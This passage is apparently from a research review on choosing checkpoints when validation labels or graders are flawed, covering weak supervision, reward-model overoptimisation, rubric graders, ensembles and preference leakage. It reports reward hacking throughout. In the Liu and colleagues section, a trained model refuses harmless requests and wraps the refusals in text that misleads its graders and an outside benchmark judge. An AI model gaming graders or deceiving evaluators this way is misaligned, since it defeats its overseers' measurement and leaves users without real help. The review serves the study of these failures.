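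Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested five weakly supervised methods on eight English text datasets. The tasks included identifying a text's topic or sentiment and finding names in it. They chose the settings and the stopping point in three ways:

- by correct validation labels
- by validation labels from the same weak sources as the training labels
- without any validation, by drawing five configurations at random.

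Every method classified texts better than the weak sources did when the validation labels were correct. With weak validation labels, the methods barely beat those sources, and the tuned models were no better than models with random settings. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain this, since six of the eight datasets had at least 1,600 validation examples.

Earlier results had looked better because researchers had tuned their methods on correct labels. *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision*, a 2022 paper on one such method, describes tuning on correct labels as standard practice. Zhu and colleagues found that about 30 correct labels per class were usually enough for most of the benefit. But with more than about 10 per class, training a model directly on the correct labels usually worked even better. *Stronger Than You Think*, a 2025 benchmark, counts weak supervision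 as useful only if it clearly beats a model trained on the correct validation labels alone.

Models can also share errors with the validation labels without having trained on those labels. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) used models' own predictions as validation labels in 18 collections of 8 to 118 ready-made classifiers. The label was the most common prediction for tasks with few classes and a randomly drawn prediction for tasks with many. In every collection, the model that scored highest on these labels was less accurate than the best model, by 0.96 to 15.93 percentage points, with a median of about 3.7.

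These losses depend partly on how much the models differ. The smallest loss was on EmoContext, an emotion recognition task, but it was still about a quarter of the range because all eight models had accuracies between 88% and 92%. On QQP, where models judge whether two questions mean the same thing, the loss was nearly as small (1.08 points), although the 101 models' accuracies ranged from 8% to 85%. The largest loss was on RTE, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and was about a third of the range among 87 models.

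When the models vote on the validation labels, a model loses points for being right where most of the others are wrong, which will often happen to a model that is much better than the rest. A shared grader in preference training has a similar effect on the validation score, although there the model agrees with the grader because it was trained on the grader's labels.

One response is to make the training and validation errors differ on purpose. Herde and colleagues describe a method by Inouye and colleagues (2017) for systematic errors confined to one part of the data. It adds artificial errors, based on an estimate of the real ones, to the training labels and leaves the validation labels unchanged. A model that fits the artificial errors then scores worse in validation. The method did better than standard cross-validation, but it requires knowing roughly what the real errors are like.

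### Choosing when to stop

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured how wrong validation labels affect the choice of checkpoint. The study covered ordinary training and ten methods designed for wrong labels, each run with three random seeds. For each run, it compared the checkpoint that was most accurate on wrong validation labels to the one that did best on the test set. This somewhat overstates the loss from wrong labels, because the second checkpoint is chosen using the test set and so benefits from luck on that data.

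One experiment used PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, with half the labels replaced by wrong ones. Validating with these labels lost an average of 2.5 points of accuracy across the eleven methods when the wrong class was random, and 3.7 points when it was one that a neural network rated as plausible for the image. Even in the second case, choosing a checkpoint with the wrong labels was much better than not choosing one. Ordinary training reached 76.3% accuracy at the chosen checkpoint, compared with 76.6% at the best one and an average of 56.5% over the last few epochs.

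Ma and colleagues call the second kind of error instance-dependent, but in their procedure the image affects only which wrong label it gets. A randomly drawn error rate determines whether it gets a wrong label at all. With only two classes, as in a preference pair, there is just one possible wrong label, so the errors would be purely random, unlike the systematic errors a grader might make. It is therefore not surprising that validation still worked, and the result is weak evidence about a grader that reliably favours long answers.

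Their datasets with real errors are more informative. In DRTiD, a set of retinal photographs, community health workers supplied the wrong labels and an expert consensus supplied the correct ones. The loss averaged 4.5 points and ranged from 0.6 to 11.7 depending on the method.

CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, comes closer to a grader with a systematic error. Software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and Ma and colleagues followed the usual practice of counting uncertain findings as absent. For the test set, eight radiologists labelled the images directly, and a finding also counted as present if they considered it uncertain but likely. The average loss was 4.3 points. With ordinary training, the checkpoint chosen by validation had an accuracy of 34.3%, compared with 43.1% for the best checkpoint and 37.1% over the last few epochs. Validation also did worse than training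 to the end for three of the other ten methods, although with three seeds some of these differences could be due to chance.

### A strong model with a weak grader

The closest case to preference training is from Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, who trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. They tested whether a strong model could become more accurate than the weaker model that labelled its training data, as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. One of their tasks was reward modelling for ChatGPT, with the weaker model serving as the grader.

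*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reports that stopping early could improve the strong model on this task and some of the other language tasks, while training too long could make it worse. The strong model apparently learns much of what is correct in the weak labels before it learns to copy their mistakes. The developer therefore needs to find the point where copying mistakes begins to outweigh learning, but held-out weak labels are poorly suited to finding it.

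Suppose the weak model is wrong on 25% of pairs. An early checkpoint of the strong model is right on 90% of the pairs the weak model gets right and on 60% of those it gets wrong. A later checkpoint is right on 96% of the first group and 20% of the second.

| Checkpoint | True accuracy | Agreement with the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Late | 77% | 92% |

A developer validating on correct labels would keep the early checkpoint. The late checkpoint scores much higher on the weak labels, but its true accuracy is 5.5 points lower. A developer relying on the weak labels would stop training only once the strong model no longer got better at imitating the weak one.

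Later theoretical papers mostly support early stopping but disagree about how much it achieves. *From Linear to Nonlinear* proves that, with plentiful data, a simplified strong model passes through an early stage at which it fits every training example that the weak model labelled correctly. According to the paper, early stopping is essential if the model effectively trains on unlimited weak labels, but not strictly necessary with a finite set. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's error and also advises against excessive training.

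*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a more sceptical account. In its framework, a few passes over weak labels don't bring the model to the right answer, however many labels there are. The starting model and the weak labels both have systematic errors, and a mixture of the two generally has them as well. On that view, early stopping can reduce the damage, but even the best stopping point would leave some of it.

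### From classes to written responses

Across these experiments, even a large share of wrong labels did little harm to the choice of model when the errors fell mostly at random or came from many different people. This fits the theorems on random label noise. Wrong labels did the most harm when the candidates made the same mistakes as the labels, as happened when the labels came from rules or from the models' own votes. The experiments also differ in the number of candidates, the spread of their accuracies and the size of the validation set, which may explain part of the contrast.

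A single reward model or prompted language model is more like a fixed rule than a crowd, because it tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses. A group of human raters falls somewhere in between, because their individual mistakes differ but they may all overrate responses with a confident tone.

The results apply most directly to reward models and to preference accuracy on held-out pairs, which are two-class problems. They are much less informative about win rates, because the grader then judges different responses from each configuration. For example, if the grader overrates a style that appears in 2% of the starting model's responses, the effect on a set of held-out pairs will be small. But if training raises that style's share to 60%, the same flaw can dominate the win rate.

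Classification also limits the damage from copying the grader, since a model that copies it perfectly is still as accurate as the grader. A model that writes responses has no such lower limit and can end up worse than it was before training, as in Wahi's example.

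## Simulations in which the true grader is known

Written responses rarely come with correct labels, and human ratings cost too much to collect throughout a training run. Researchers often get around this with a simulation in which they define a strong grader's verdicts as the truth. In the basic design, this reference grader labels a set of responses, a weaker grader learns from the labels, and a language model trains against the weaker grader. The researchers can use the reference grader to measure the quality of the model's responses at any checkpoint.

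The weaker grader, or training grader, represents the shared grader. It supplies the training signal, and a developer with no other grader would also use it for validation.

### The 2022 experiments

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known simulation of this kind in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family. Their reference grader was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained new reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and measured held-out loss on the other 10,000.

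Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each new reward model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling. They plotted the reference score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10 for the best of 60,000.

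In both cases the reference score rose and then fell. Two simple curves fitted it well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in reference score over the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ before testing it up to 60,000, so its success beyond 1,000 was a real prediction. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

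The training grader's score had no such peak. It kept rising, and at larger distances it grew roughly in proportion to $d$.

These curves average over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much messier. One prompt was the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 responses, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the reference grader scored at 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the reference grader scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the reference grader scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. A sponge is the usual answer, so the reference grader isn't always right either.

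### From real gains to grader overfitting

Suppose a developer trains by reinforcement learning and saves five checkpoints. The table uses the second formula with made-up constants, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, and a training grader whose score rises by one point for each unit of $d$.

| Checkpoint | KL divergence | Training grader's score | Reference score | Change in reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
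| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.45 | +1.45 |
| 2 (reference grader's choice) | 16 | 4 | 1.78 | +0.34 |
| 3 | 36 | 6 | 1.70 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | 1.35 | −0.35 |
| 5 (training grader's choice) | 100 | 10 | 0.79 | −0.56 |

Up to checkpoint 1, most of the gain is real. The model is still writing responses like those in the labelled pairs, and the training grader learned from those pairs which responses are better. If clear and complete answers scored well there, the model's answers become clearer and more complete.

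Between checkpoints 1 and 2, only about a sixth of the gain in score is real. The model has already made the easy improvements, and further gains come increasingly from features the grader overrates. The model's responses also become less like the labelled ones, so the grader has to extrapolate.

After checkpoint 2, the grader's errors dominate. The model now mostly writes responses that the grader seldom or never saw, and training selects the ones it overrates most. Gao and colleagues think that this failure accounts for most of the $b$ term in their curves. The training grader's score still rises by two points per checkpoint, as it did when the gains were real, so the change doesn't show in its curve. A developer who trusts this score keeps checkpoint 5 and has a selection loss of about one point, more than half the gain available at checkpoint 2.

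New prompts would not help, because the score would rise on those as well, but new labels might. Gao and colleagues use their formula to predict what happens if a developer pauses training, has the reference grader label the model's current responses, and fits a new reward model to those labels. With $k$ equally spaced rounds, the gain at distance $d$ grows by $b\,d \ln k$. In the table, two rounds instead of one would raise the reference score at checkpoint 5 from 0.79 to about 3.6. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that distances add up, which the study did not test.

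### What moves the peak

A penalty on KL divergence is the standard protection against this, but in these experiments it offered little benefit over stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that the reference score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle closer to that point, an effect they compare to early stopping. If that holds generally, penalty strength and stopping point are two ways of making the same choice, and the training grader's score is misleading for both. At a given distance, the penalty even raised the training grader's score without measurably improving the reference score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

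As the reward model grew, $b$ fell smoothly, so the reference score peaked later and higher. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter model started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

More labelled pairs also delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same pairs helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 pairs gave a held-out loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over those pairs gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different pairs gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues could not find as clean a formula for the effect of the amount of data as for the effect of the reward model's size.

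Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat each possible response as having a quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The training data contains $M$ comparisons, a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the model may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point. They prove that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

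$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The two terms are separate limits, one set by $K$ and the other by the data. Moving by $K$ is roughly like choosing the best of $e^K$ responses, and the best of that many normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above the average. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the data doesn't help the model choose among the rest. Once $K$ passes $\ln(1 + 2pM)$, further movement can't raise the limit set by the data, though it can still raise the training grader's score.

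Aouad and colleagues ran a modern version of the 2022 simulation. The reference grader was a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The training graders had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues used each training grader to select among up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest reference score reached. For the smallest grader, a formula based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself.

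The data clearly favours very slow growth, but the exact form is less certain. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0% for the same grader, and it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when the labels contained random errors. The square root had a statistically significant advantage only for the larger graders. Either way, more data from the same grader adds little. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 11%.

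Gao and colleagues' formula describes the whole rise and fall for one reward model. The formula from Aouad and colleagues describes how the best attainable point depends on the data, but doesn't specify the shape of the decline. A developer can't use the newer formula to decide when to stop, because $p$ is unknown. For example, with 300,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at a KL divergence of about 13 if every labelled response is relevant to every prompt, and at about 6 if only one in a thousand is. The experiments used the reference score to locate the peak. Aouad and colleagues only reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

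### How often selection makes things worse

The simulations might suggest that every grader eventually does harm. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for such declines on five tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, science questions and programming, so that the truth didn't depend on another model. They had 13 reward models rank responses from public sets of 32 per prompt, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task.

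In 59 of the 65 cases, the top-scoring eighth of the responses was no worse than average. All six exceptions were in programming. One reward model in that group did best when choosing between two responses and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness when choosing among 32. Three others reduced correctness from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. Gui and colleagues also had four reward models choose among up to 256 answers to mathematics problems. When a reward model was given both the question and the answer, none of the declines was statistically clear.

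These results are evidence against a collapse under mild selection with a decent reward model, but they are much weaker evidence about long training runs. Choosing the best of 32 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.5, and every candidate still comes from the starting model. A flaw in the top 1% of scores affects the choice among 4 responses about 4% of the time, and among 32 about 28% of the time. Reinforcement learning can go much further and produce responses that the starting model would almost never write.

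Gui and colleagues also extend the regression argument to other kinds of error. They assume that true quality stays within a fixed range and that the errors are independent of it. As selection gets stricter, quality climbs towards the top of the range if the errors are normally distributed, but levels off if they have somewhat fatter tails. If extreme errors are common enough, the highest scores eventually carry no information about quality, and selection does no better than picking at random. Selection can do worse than random if the errors instead vary most among bad responses, since the highest score then probably belongs to a bad response with a huge error. In one simulated case where selection failed, the grader still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

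### Two graders watching one run

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked a similar divergence in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The training grader, GPT-4o mini, checked each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response to that particular prompt. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's responses to a separate set of prompts. The stronger grader cost about 20 times as much, so they did not use it for the training reward. It played no part in producing the training grader either, which makes the design looser than the 2022 one. Yang and colleagues treat the stronger grader's scores as their best estimate of quality, not as the truth.

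They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 health questions with criteria written by physicians. The training grader's score and the reference grader's score both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. Choosing a checkpoint by the training grader's score would therefore give one near the end of the run, while choosing by the reference score would give one near step 240. On science questions, the reference score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

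Neither the scored test prompts nor their criteria had appeared in training. The training grader's score still rose on these prompts, so validating on new prompts with that grader would not have revealed the decline.

A bias in either grader could explain the divergence if it changes with the responses, but a constant bias can't. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at the responses. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on the science questions every one ran to the length limit. The training grader's mistakes were also almost all in the same direction. On the medical questions at step 600, the training grader accepted 41.5% of all criteria when the reference grader rejected them, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%.

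To remedy this, they leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. All responses to the same prompt are graded on the same shortened rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair. The table shows reference scores for the 8-billion-parameter model with full rubrics and with about half of the criteria left out.

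| Test set | Criteria used in training | Highest reference score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | All | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | All | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria reduced the decline but did not prevent it. On the science questions, the model trained with dropout lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 for the model trained on full rubrics. The peaks hardly differed. A developer with access to the reference score could have trained on full rubrics, stopped near step 200, and done about ten points better on science than the average late checkpoint with dropout. Some of that advantage, though probably not most of it, is luck, because the highest of 30 noisy measurements tends to be too high.

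The smaller gains are uncertain because Yang and colleagues ran most configurations only once. One exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, where dropping half of the criteria raised the late average from 23.2% to 26.2% in one run, but the average was 23.1% in the other.

If a separate score shows a peak, the stopping rule can be simple. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose stopping after two successive falls in a separate evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint so far. In their simulation, the rule caught 99% of the runs that were overfitting and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. But they assumed the shape of the training curves, modelling the overfitting ones on Gao and colleagues' results. The simulation is therefore evidence that the rule can find a peak in noisy scores, but not of how often real runs have one.

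### When the reference grader is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed the 2022 design with language models as graders. The reference grader was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores, using about 164,000 examples. They then used these models as training graders for three other language models, which they trained by reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout this training, they measured the training grader's score and the reference grader's score on 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

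The first set of training graders gave a score without writing out any reasoning. Most of the language models eventually reached the maximum of 9 from their training grader on the held-out prompts, while their reference scores collapsed. Larger training graders delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak in the reference score, much as larger reward models had in 2022, but none prevented the collapse. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths that Liu and colleagues tried with the 14-billion-parameter grader.

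The second set of graders first learned to imitate the reference grader's written reasoning, then reasoned in writing before giving a score. The training score again rose almost to the maximum, but this time the reference score rose with it.

The usual check on a grader did not predict which of these would happen. Before training any language model, Liu and colleagues had measured how well each grader agreed with the reference grader on 738 held-out examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

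| Training grader | Agreement with the reference grader | Reference score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, scores directly, with criteria written by the reference grader | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasons first, never saw the reference grader's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasons first, never saw the reference grader's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasons first, imitated the reference grader's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
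| 8B, reasons first, imitated the reference grader's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

The grader with the highest agreement in the table led to a collapse, while one with nearly the lowest agreement did not. This is probably because the 738 examples were ordinary responses from an existing dataset. Agreement on them measured how well a grader judged that kind of text, but not how well it would judge text that a model had optimised to score highly with it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss withstood optimisation equally well. Their reward models were all of one type, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't hold for graders that work in different ways.

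The graders that had imitated the reference grader's reasoning produced models with high reference scores. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, which suggested that the models had discovered something. Liu and colleagues then read the responses. In the run they examined most closely, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse harmless requests and to surround its refusals with text that misled the grader about what the task allowed and how good the response was. The more than 100 responses they inspected all used this strategy and would have been useless to a person asking for help.

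The reference grader's instructions already required very poor marks for responses designed to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this particular strategy, but the grader still failed to detect it.

This exposes a weakness in the design. The reference grader is also a model, and training can exploit its errors even when it never supplies the reward directly. Here that probably happened through the training grader, which had learned to reason like the reference grader, so a response that fooled one was likely to fool the other. The graders without access to that reasoning made different errors, and the reference grader could detect the damage when a model exploited them. A simulation therefore tends to miss the errors that the two graders share. Gao and colleagues had named a related problem as the main limitation of their study. Labels can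 differ from what people want, and an experiment that defines the labels as correct can't measure the difference.

The deception also worked on a grader from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. Its prompts differ from the ones Liu and colleagues trained on, and GPT-4.1 chooses between two responses instead of giving a score. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 89.6% of the creative writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the benchmark's difficult technical prompts, it won only 39.1%. A second version, trained with a grader that compared pairs of responses, also learned to mislead the grader. It reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, almost level with o3 on both.

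The other two language models did not do as well on the benchmark, so the strategy doesn't always transfer. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same company, which may have made it easier to fool both. But GPT-4.1 had labelled none of the training data, which makes it a separate grader by the usual definition, and it still ranked a model that had learned to deceive its graders among the best available.

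## Validating with a second model as grader

A second grader exposes an error in the first only if it doesn't make the same error itself. Suppose two graders judge the same preference pairs. The first is wrong on a share $p_1$ of them, the second on a share $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Both are then wrong on a share

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

of the pairs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this identity for models that check factual claims, but the algebra is the same for preference pairs. When both graders are wrong about a pair, they agree on the worse response, so comparing their verdicts reveals nothing.

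If two graders each mislabel 25% of pairs and their errors are independent, the second disagrees with 75% of the first's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that falls to 48%, and at a correlation of 0.9 it falls to less than 8%. The correlation depends on what the graders have in common, which may be their labellers, training data, starting model or level of ability.

### Two halves of the same human data

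The second grader most similar to a reward model is another reward model trained on different comparisons by the same people. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested such pairs at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split crowdworkers' comparisons into two halves and trained reward models on each, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The "train" models, from one half, supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, while the "test" models, from the other half, only scored the results.

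Seven language models, also from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, learned from the largest train model. In a second set of runs, each learned from a train model of its own size. All seven test models scored the responses in both sets of runs. Because the raw scores of different reward models do not share a zero point, Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score on a fixed set of texts before comparing them.

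The train and test scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave clearly higher scores than the test model. Larger reward models were more robust, and language models trained with small reward models eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter test model.

The test model therefore detected some grader overfitting, but it may not have shown when to stop training. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that both scores rose while a gap opened between them, so a developer who picked the checkpoint with the best test score might still have chosen a late one.

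Bai and colleagues warn that the experiment isn't conclusive, because the train and test models may make the same errors. Both learned the preferences of the same crowdworkers, and both started from language models with the same pretraining (the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text). The two models would probably share the error in one of the paper's examples, where a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The paper's reward models strongly preferred the fluent one.

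Splitting the data lowers accuracy only slightly. According to a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data, halving the number of comparisons lowers a reward model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

They also compared a reward model's predictions to crowdworkers' verdicts on later models. Each crowdworker talked to two models at once and chose the better response at every turn, and these choices determined the models' Elo ratings. The reward model's scores predicted much higher ratings than the models earned. A significant part of the difference came from the prompts. During training, the reward model scored single responses at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' conversations the models under test also wrote the earlier turns.

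The rest of the difference probably includes real errors by the reward model. But the models in this test had learned from a reward model trained on all the data rather than half of it, so we can't tell from the ratings how many of those errors a test model would have detected. The ratings also came from the same pool of people as the training labels, so they couldn't expose a bias the crowdworkers shared.

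### The same labels with different random seeds

Another easy way to get a second grader is to retrain the reward model with a different random seed. Researchers have mostly used such models in ensembles, which combine their scores into one training reward. Like a second validation grader, an ensemble offers protection because some of its members may not share an error.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' simulation with five reward models trained on identical labels. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the final scoring layer. A larger reward model served as the reference grader. The study ran the simulation both with correct labels and with a random 25% of them wrong.

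They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-$n$ sampling up to 12,500 responses, the reference score never declined when they used the lowest score or the penalised average, but it did decline with the plain average when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the penalised average reduced the decline, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, which noticeably reduced the final reference score.

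These conditions favoured the ensemble, because the labels contained no systematic error for all five models to learn.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained a small language model, T5, five times at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each pretrained model. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 770-million-parameter models averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

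The reward models' differences appeared when one of them picked the best of several responses and the others scored its choice lower than it did. Reward models from a different pretraining run gave the choice lower scores than those from the same run, which suggests that shared pretraining had given models from the same run some of the same errors. Two reward models from different runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

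Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models also worked better. On the summaries, choosing responses by the average score of five such models gave a win rate of 90%, compared with 87.3% for five models from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons.

Some errors remained even with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the responses became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five members rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores did not prevent them.

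Eisenstein and colleagues then graded the same trained models with both the larger reward model and PaLM 2, a language model from Google. The reward model had learned from the same preference data as the training graders, while PaLM 2 had not seen this data and judged responses from a written prompt. With PaLM 2 as grader, the win rate fell in more cases as the trained model moved away from its starting point. The reward model was therefore more lenient, as one would expect if it shared some of the errors in the training labels.

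Low disagreement within an ensemble can be misleading. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider $J$ graders whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$. If the graders have no other consistent differences in how they score a prompt, then

$$\text{error variance of the average} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

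where disagreement is the variance of the graders' scores around their average. With five graders and $\sigma^2 = 1$, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts disagreement from 0.40 to 0.08, while the error variance of the average rises from 0.60 to 0.92. The ensemble looks more certain and is less reliable. Adding members doesn't remove the shared part. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) states that if the members share a systematic bias, a growing ensemble converges on the policy that fits their biased average.

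### A grader related to the training data

A prompted language model from another company avoids the shared fine-tuning, but it may have helped create the training data in another way. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on responses written by a language model. They define preference leakage as the inflation of a trained model's score because the judge is related to the model that wrote those responses. The two are related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if both belong to the same family, such as GPT.

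A language model can write the training responses, label them, or do both in one project. A model that imitates written responses takes on the writer's style directly, whereas a labeller only chooses between responses that may have come from elsewhere.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each generated responses to the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate student model on each set by supervised fine-tuning, then compared the students in pairs on two chat benchmarks, using the same three models as judges. The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 40% of the time with Gemini as judge, the average is 50% and the leakage score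 is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen2.5 14B, the corresponding scores were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. The score was large only for pairs that included Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may grade similarly, or Gemini alone may account for most of the effect.

The score can be positive even if only one judge is biased. If the true win rate in the example is 60%, GPT-4o is right and only Gemini is wrong. A separate test, which used human labels to decide which response was better, gives more direct evidence of favouritism, at least for GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly preferred responses from models trained on its outputs more often than it wrongly rejected them, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 points.

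Leakage weakened as the relationship grew more distant. The table shows average scores for Mistral students trained on data from the GPT and Gemini lines.

| Judge's relation to the writer of the training responses | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's responses to other prompts | 22.3% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's responses to the same prompts | 19.3% |
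| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The last figure may be low partly because older judges are weaker. A judge that often guesses gives both students a win rate near 50%, which makes any favouritism look smaller.

Li and colleagues also tested a shared grader directly. They had GPT-4o and Gemini label pairs of responses for DPO, then used them to judge the trained models. The leakage score was 5.2%, much lower than when those two models had written the responses. If the average win rate is 50%, that score corresponds to win rates of about 52.6% and 47.4%. This was one experiment with one small student model, and the effect would probably be larger for a developer who tried many configurations and kept the one the judge scored highest.

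When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' responses, the judges did about as well as guessing, so recognition apparently doesn't explain why they favoured those students. But a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written a response 82% of the time, so the students had learned distinctive patterns. Rewriting responses to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Another judge with the same preferences could therefore reward the same patterns, even if it comes from a different company.

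### Shared mistakes across companies

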